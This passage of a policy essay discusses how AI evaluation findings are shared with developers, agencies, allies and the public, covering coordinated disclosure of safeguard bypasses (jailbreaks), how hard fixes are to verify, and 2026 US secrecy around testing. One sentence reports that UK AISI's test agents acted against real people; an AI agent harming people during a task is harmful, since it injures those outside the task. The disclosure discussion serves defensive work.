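Some historical cases appear to count against the theory. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, argues this more forcefully. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past institutions may have suppressed independent action so strongly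 that the curse helped to offset this. If the second explanation is right, the advice to conform is weakest in organisations that already tend not to disclose information, such as security agencies.

### The case against secrecy

The best general argument for secrecy is that officials can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. This justifies waiting when the danger is serious and the delay does little harm. For AI tests, delay can be harmful because a result may be out of date within months.

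Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the Active Site trial had been secret, outside researchers could not have reanalysed its failures, and officials might still believe that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. An error that makes a model look safe is especially dangerous in a classified report, because the few people who read it may have no reason to question a reassuring result.

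People who could defend against an attack also need to know what models can do. A company that screens DNA orders cannot prepare for an evasion method it does not know about. When the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders objected that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, the Associated Press reported. Many could make that comparison because they used other models in their own work, but they could not have checked a secret score in the same way.

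Agencies also tend to classify too much, because officials may lose their careers for releasing something an attacker later uses but rarely suffer for withholding a harmless report. The nuclear rules forbid officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials comply. Even Warren, who sided with the government over the hydrogen bomb, noted that in the Pentagon Papers case the government had shown little danger beyond some embarrassment.

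The argument for secrecy is much weaker for rules and procedures than for weapon designs. Attackers might learn something from the exact threshold or the test questions, but hardly anything from the length of a review or the procedure for an appeal. Yet Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that in August 2026 the White House would not say who had seen its confidential testing framework or when companies would use it.

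Secrecy can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Under the nuclear rules, authors can use a less conspicuous method, moving the secret material to a classified addendum and publishing the rest. A testing team could likewise publish its methods, sample sizes and margins of error while withholding the transcripts. That works only if the main finding is safe to reveal, and sometimes the finding is the most sensitive part of the report.

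## Who is told what

Testers can give each audience a different version of a result if they separate the details that are safe to share from the dangerous ones. The public usually gets the least detailed version, and the developer needs a fairly full one because only the developer can change the model.

### The developer

What testers tell a developer depends on what they found. If they got past a safeguard, they have to share the exact prompts, because the developer needs to reproduce the weakness to fix it. If they found that the model is good at a dangerous task, they can share a score and a general description but withhold any classified grades and the test questions, which the developer could use to train the model.

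Executive Order 14409 promises developers little feedback from the classified cyber benchmark, since agencies need only share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that companies in the scheme will learn their own scores, but warns that developers without security clearances may not. A safety team told only that its model crossed a secret threshold can restrict the model, but does not know which weaknesses to work on.

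De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes giving the developer a written explanation of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and a right of appeal to another authority. A company needs to understand a decision in order to challenge it. The proposal would work better for procedural errors than for disputes about a secret question, where the redactions might cover the point in dispute.

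### Reporting a way past a safeguard

Many people who find weaknesses in a model work for neither the developer nor a government. Software companies have a routine called coordinated disclosure for reports of weaknesses in their products. The finder tells the company privately, the company writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details once customers have had time to install it.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how far this routine would work for AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes. A bounty programme rewards people who find a way past a safeguard, and a disclosure programme gives them somewhere to report it.

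Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice to developers, which is to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two agencies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a model will be used, and how public the programmes should be.

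They also asked how companies could cooperate on an attack that works against several models. A software flaw usually belongs to one product, but an attack that defeats four companies' safeguards has no obvious owner, and a finder who tells only one company leaves the other three exposed. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between software disclosure and AI security, lists ownership among the unresolved problems and argues that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". That seems too pessimistic about the simple parts of those processes, such as having an address for reports.

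In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The largest developers do better, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched bounty programmes by the time of the British advice. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they had found, and that companies can usually fix a problem once they know about it.

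### Why a fix is harder to verify

A software flaw usually comes from particular lines of code. The company changes those lines and runs the attack again, and if the patch is right, the attack fails every time. A language model has no such lines to inspect, and its answers vary between attempts. Retraining it or adding a classifier makes a bad answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Suppose a bypass worked on 5% of attempts before the fix, and a tester tries it ten times afterwards without success. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the bypass had originally worked half the time, that chance would be about one in 1,000, so ten failures would be strong evidence that something had changed. How much a retest shows therefore depends heavily on the original rate. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*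 (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts.

Someone who finds a bypass and agrees to stay silent until the company fixes it may have no clear date on which to publish, because a fix is hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the bypass now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row, and that result covers only one wording of the prompt. A filter trained to catch the reported prompt may miss a paraphrase, and broadening it to catch every paraphrase may block legitimate researchers. The weakness may also return in the next version of the model.

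In the summer of 2026, outsiders, including customers, had no way to check whether Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns about its newest models. The government restricted the models for nearly three weeks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted the ban, saying that the company had addressed those concerns, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*.

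### Other government agencies

Agencies can share more detail with one another than with a company, because their staff may hold the necessary clearances. Through the TRAINS taskforce, for example, a worrying result in one field can prompt tests in another. Testers may still have to withhold a developer's trade secrets from colleagues who don't need them.

A cyber test can reveal both that a model is good at hacking and that a widely used program has a flaw. The program's maker needs to be told about the flaw, regardless of who is allowed to know the model's score. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that checks software vulnerabilities and coordinates the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse would be a natural place to report a flaw found during a test, though the order does not require testers to use it.

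A government team may not be told what other agencies learn about a model. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that a section on AI threats in the June 2026 national security memorandum mentions security officials but not CAISI. If CAISI's biologists did not hear that a model had crossed the NSA's cyber threshold, they might not know to test that model first.

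### Other developers

AI companies compete, but they also face many of the same attackers. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways past a safeguard or methods of corrupting training data
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate models, and how
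- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks

The Forum publishes general information on its website and keeps a private channel for details of capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats, its director wrote in testimony for a June 2026 hearing (Meserole, 2026).

Companies probably find it easier to share information about vulnerabilities and threats than about capabilities. Warning others about a new kind of attack does a company little harm, but warning them that its unreleased model is unexpectedly good at virology tells competitors about a product. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. It also describes companies voluntarily briefing governments, sometimes informally, on a new capability or on preliminary red-team findings.

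A government's own findings do not automatically enter the private channel. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access to a model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so officials would probably need the developer's consent before telling its competitors about a result. Developers outside the Forum, including some that make open models, are not entitled to the information its members share.

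### Allied governments

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to AISI's list of its work. That autumn they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they also assessed Kimi K3 together. AISI has also agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute.

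A wider network concentrates on methods, and its first joint guidance explains how to run tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten members can share a method with little risk, but sharing a finding about an unreleased model would need the developer's permission and create many more places from which it could leak. Nuclear findings are even harder to share because US law allows the transfer of Restricted Data to another country only under a special agreement.

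An ally with its own testers and access to the same model can repeat a test instead of only reading the report. It then doesn't need to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for its use, which Hickok doubts many foreign governments will do.

### The public

Testers who publish differ widely in what they leave out. Los Alamos published its whole proinsulin protocol, so another laboratory could repeat the trial exactly. It could do this because the task was harmless.

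Scale AI published overall results for its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, but kept the test data private, as much for accuracy as for security. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

Liu and colleagues designed ABC-Bench to measure dangerous skills while minimising information hazards. Their paper describes each task, the tools the models were given and the marking criteria. AI companies report results on these tasks in their own documents under names such as "Screening Evasion", so a reader who finds only a line there can look up what the test involved in the paper.

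Government tests are usually harder to follow up. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 list red teaming with CAISI among the work on biological risks, but the mention is too brief for readers to work out what the government found. The developer chooses the wording, and a short summary may leave out a disagreement between the company and the testers.

UK AISI published an account of its failure a week after discovering that its agents had acted against real people. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Disclosing the failure embarrassed the institute but showed other testers that the same thing could happen to them.

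State laws now require some publication, with exceptions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions on similar grounds, but gave state officials the right to see a copy with only the redactions required by federal law.

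Requiring a company to explain its redactions is valuable because readers then know that something is missing. But the exceptions are broad, and the company initially decides what they cover. It could treat a poor test result as both a trade secret and a danger to public safety.

### How American public reporting narrowed

CAISI used to publish assessments of important models. On 1 May 2026, for example, it published one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. According to the Hindustan Times, within days of Trump's executive order of 2 June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre continued to evaluate models internally. White House officials had already told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

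That explanation suggests a temporary pause, but the people who described the order to the newspaper also gave a political explanation. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and some were upset that a new group would do work CAISI was already doing. Concern about models that can carry out cyberattacks was part of the background. These reasons are compatible, since an official who believes testing is a security matter will naturally want security officials to control it.

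On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Budd (2026)). In his letter he supports the NSA's role and argues that open findings help other researchers. He also points out that CAISI warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek.

The halt was not complete. CAISI released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 six days later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway (NIST (2026)). Both reports were mainly about Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for foreign competitors. If so, the public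 would learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most Americans use.

Publication does not appear to have resumed since then. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes the centre, by then called CAISSI, as having stopped publishing research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it. DualChem came out in October, but Scale, not the government, announced the scores.

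The framework for testing models before release became secret in the same period. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia went to Washington to review the framework, which the White House had no plans to publish. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether officials wanted to protect national security, avoid outside comment or do something else. CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, later wrote to the White House asking for the framework's release.

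As Hickok acknowledges, a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but the rules around it could still be public. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. Under those controls, the government published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified.

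The comparison is imperfect, because a company knows the key length from its own design but has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. De Mooy suggests a rough public screen based on computing power or capability, but concedes that computing power is a poor definition of risk. A rough screen would still be enough to warn a developer that a review was likely. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had been approved for early access to restricted models, without any published criteria for choosing those organisations.

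### One finding in five versions

Suppose a government trial finds that model X raised novices' success at stage Y of a biological project from 10% to 30%. In groups of 60, six people succeeded without the model and 18 with it. The table shows what each audience might receive.

| Audience | Version it might receive | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of model X | Both success rates, a general description of stage Y, and chat records without the secret parts | Whether the model still gives the same advice, and whether its filters would block it | Whether the testers marked the novices' work correctly |
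| Another agency, with clearances | The full report, including the protocol and the reasons people failed | The statistics, the marking, and whether stage Y is a real obstacle | Whether a second trial would give the same result |
| Other developers | A warning that a current model helps novices with this kind of work | Whether their own models do well on similar tasks | The size of the effect, and whether the model caused it |
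| Allied government | The success rates and the method, perhaps with access to the model | Whether its own trial gives a similar result | Any secret intelligence behind the choice of stage Y |
| Public | A statement that a frontier model gave novices significant help with one step | Very little | The model, the stage, the size of the effect and the quality of the trial |

The public version would be much more informative if it gave the group sizes along with the two percentages, and this would add little risk because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how many people took part. Without the group sizes, readers could not tell whether to take the percentages seriously. With ten people in each group, the result would be one success against three, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 58% of the time. With 60 in each group, chance would produce such a gap about 1%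 of the time.

Naming stage Y is riskier, because it could show an attacker where to concentrate. But without the name, readers can't tell whether the model helped at the hardest stage or at one that most people would eventually get through without it. Testers could instead say whether experts consider the stage a major obstacle. Customers and regulators need to know the model's name, but publishing it would also inform anyone looking for the most helpful model. Testers could wait to name the model until the developer had added safeguards, but that would not help with an open model.

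### Checking a result that stays secret

Reviewers with security clearances can examine material that is withheld from the public. Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 gives the Government Accountability Office no role and does not require unclassified summaries for Congress. Congress can still use its general power to investigate, but an investigation that depends on a senator's request is less reliable than a routine one. De Mooy wants to require the testing agencies to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report.

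Reviewers don't need to repeat all the work. If 5% of the official answers in a secret set of 600 questions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 questions chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. The public still has to trust the reviewer, so one chosen by the agency under review would add little. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators, which would address a similar weakness in tests that companies commission.

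In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used a classified annex for a report on Chinese AI models. The report's findings and recommendations are public, so outsiders can test the public reasoning, and members of Congress with access can judge whether the annex supports it. This arrangement works best when the public part gives enough evidence for the main conclusion, since most readers would otherwise have to take that conclusion on trust.

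Testers who publish their method but withhold their questions can also run the secret test on open models and publish those scores. Outsiders can then run their own tests on the same models, and if the two sets of results broadly agree, they have some reason to believe the secret test's score for an unreleased model. The Kimi K3 assessment came close to this by combining AISI's own cyber range with a public benchmark. Now that K3's weights are available, outside researchers can repeat the public part for K3, though not for the American models, which the testers ran with safeguards disabled.

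To show that they did not change the rules after seeing the result, testers can also publish a hash of their questions and pass mark before a trial. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and altering even one word produces a different string. A reviewer who later sees the document can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it, though this does not show that the questions were good. Testers should add a long random string to the document before hashing it, or outsiders might be able to guess a short secret and use the hash to confirm the guess.

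According to De Mooy, the public should at least get yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with prompt notice and the reason whenever a review leads to a restriction. Because only a few companies take part, even these totals might reveal whose model had failed. Customers would notice a restriction anyway, as they did when Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, and knowing the reason would help them judge whether to rely on the model when it came back.
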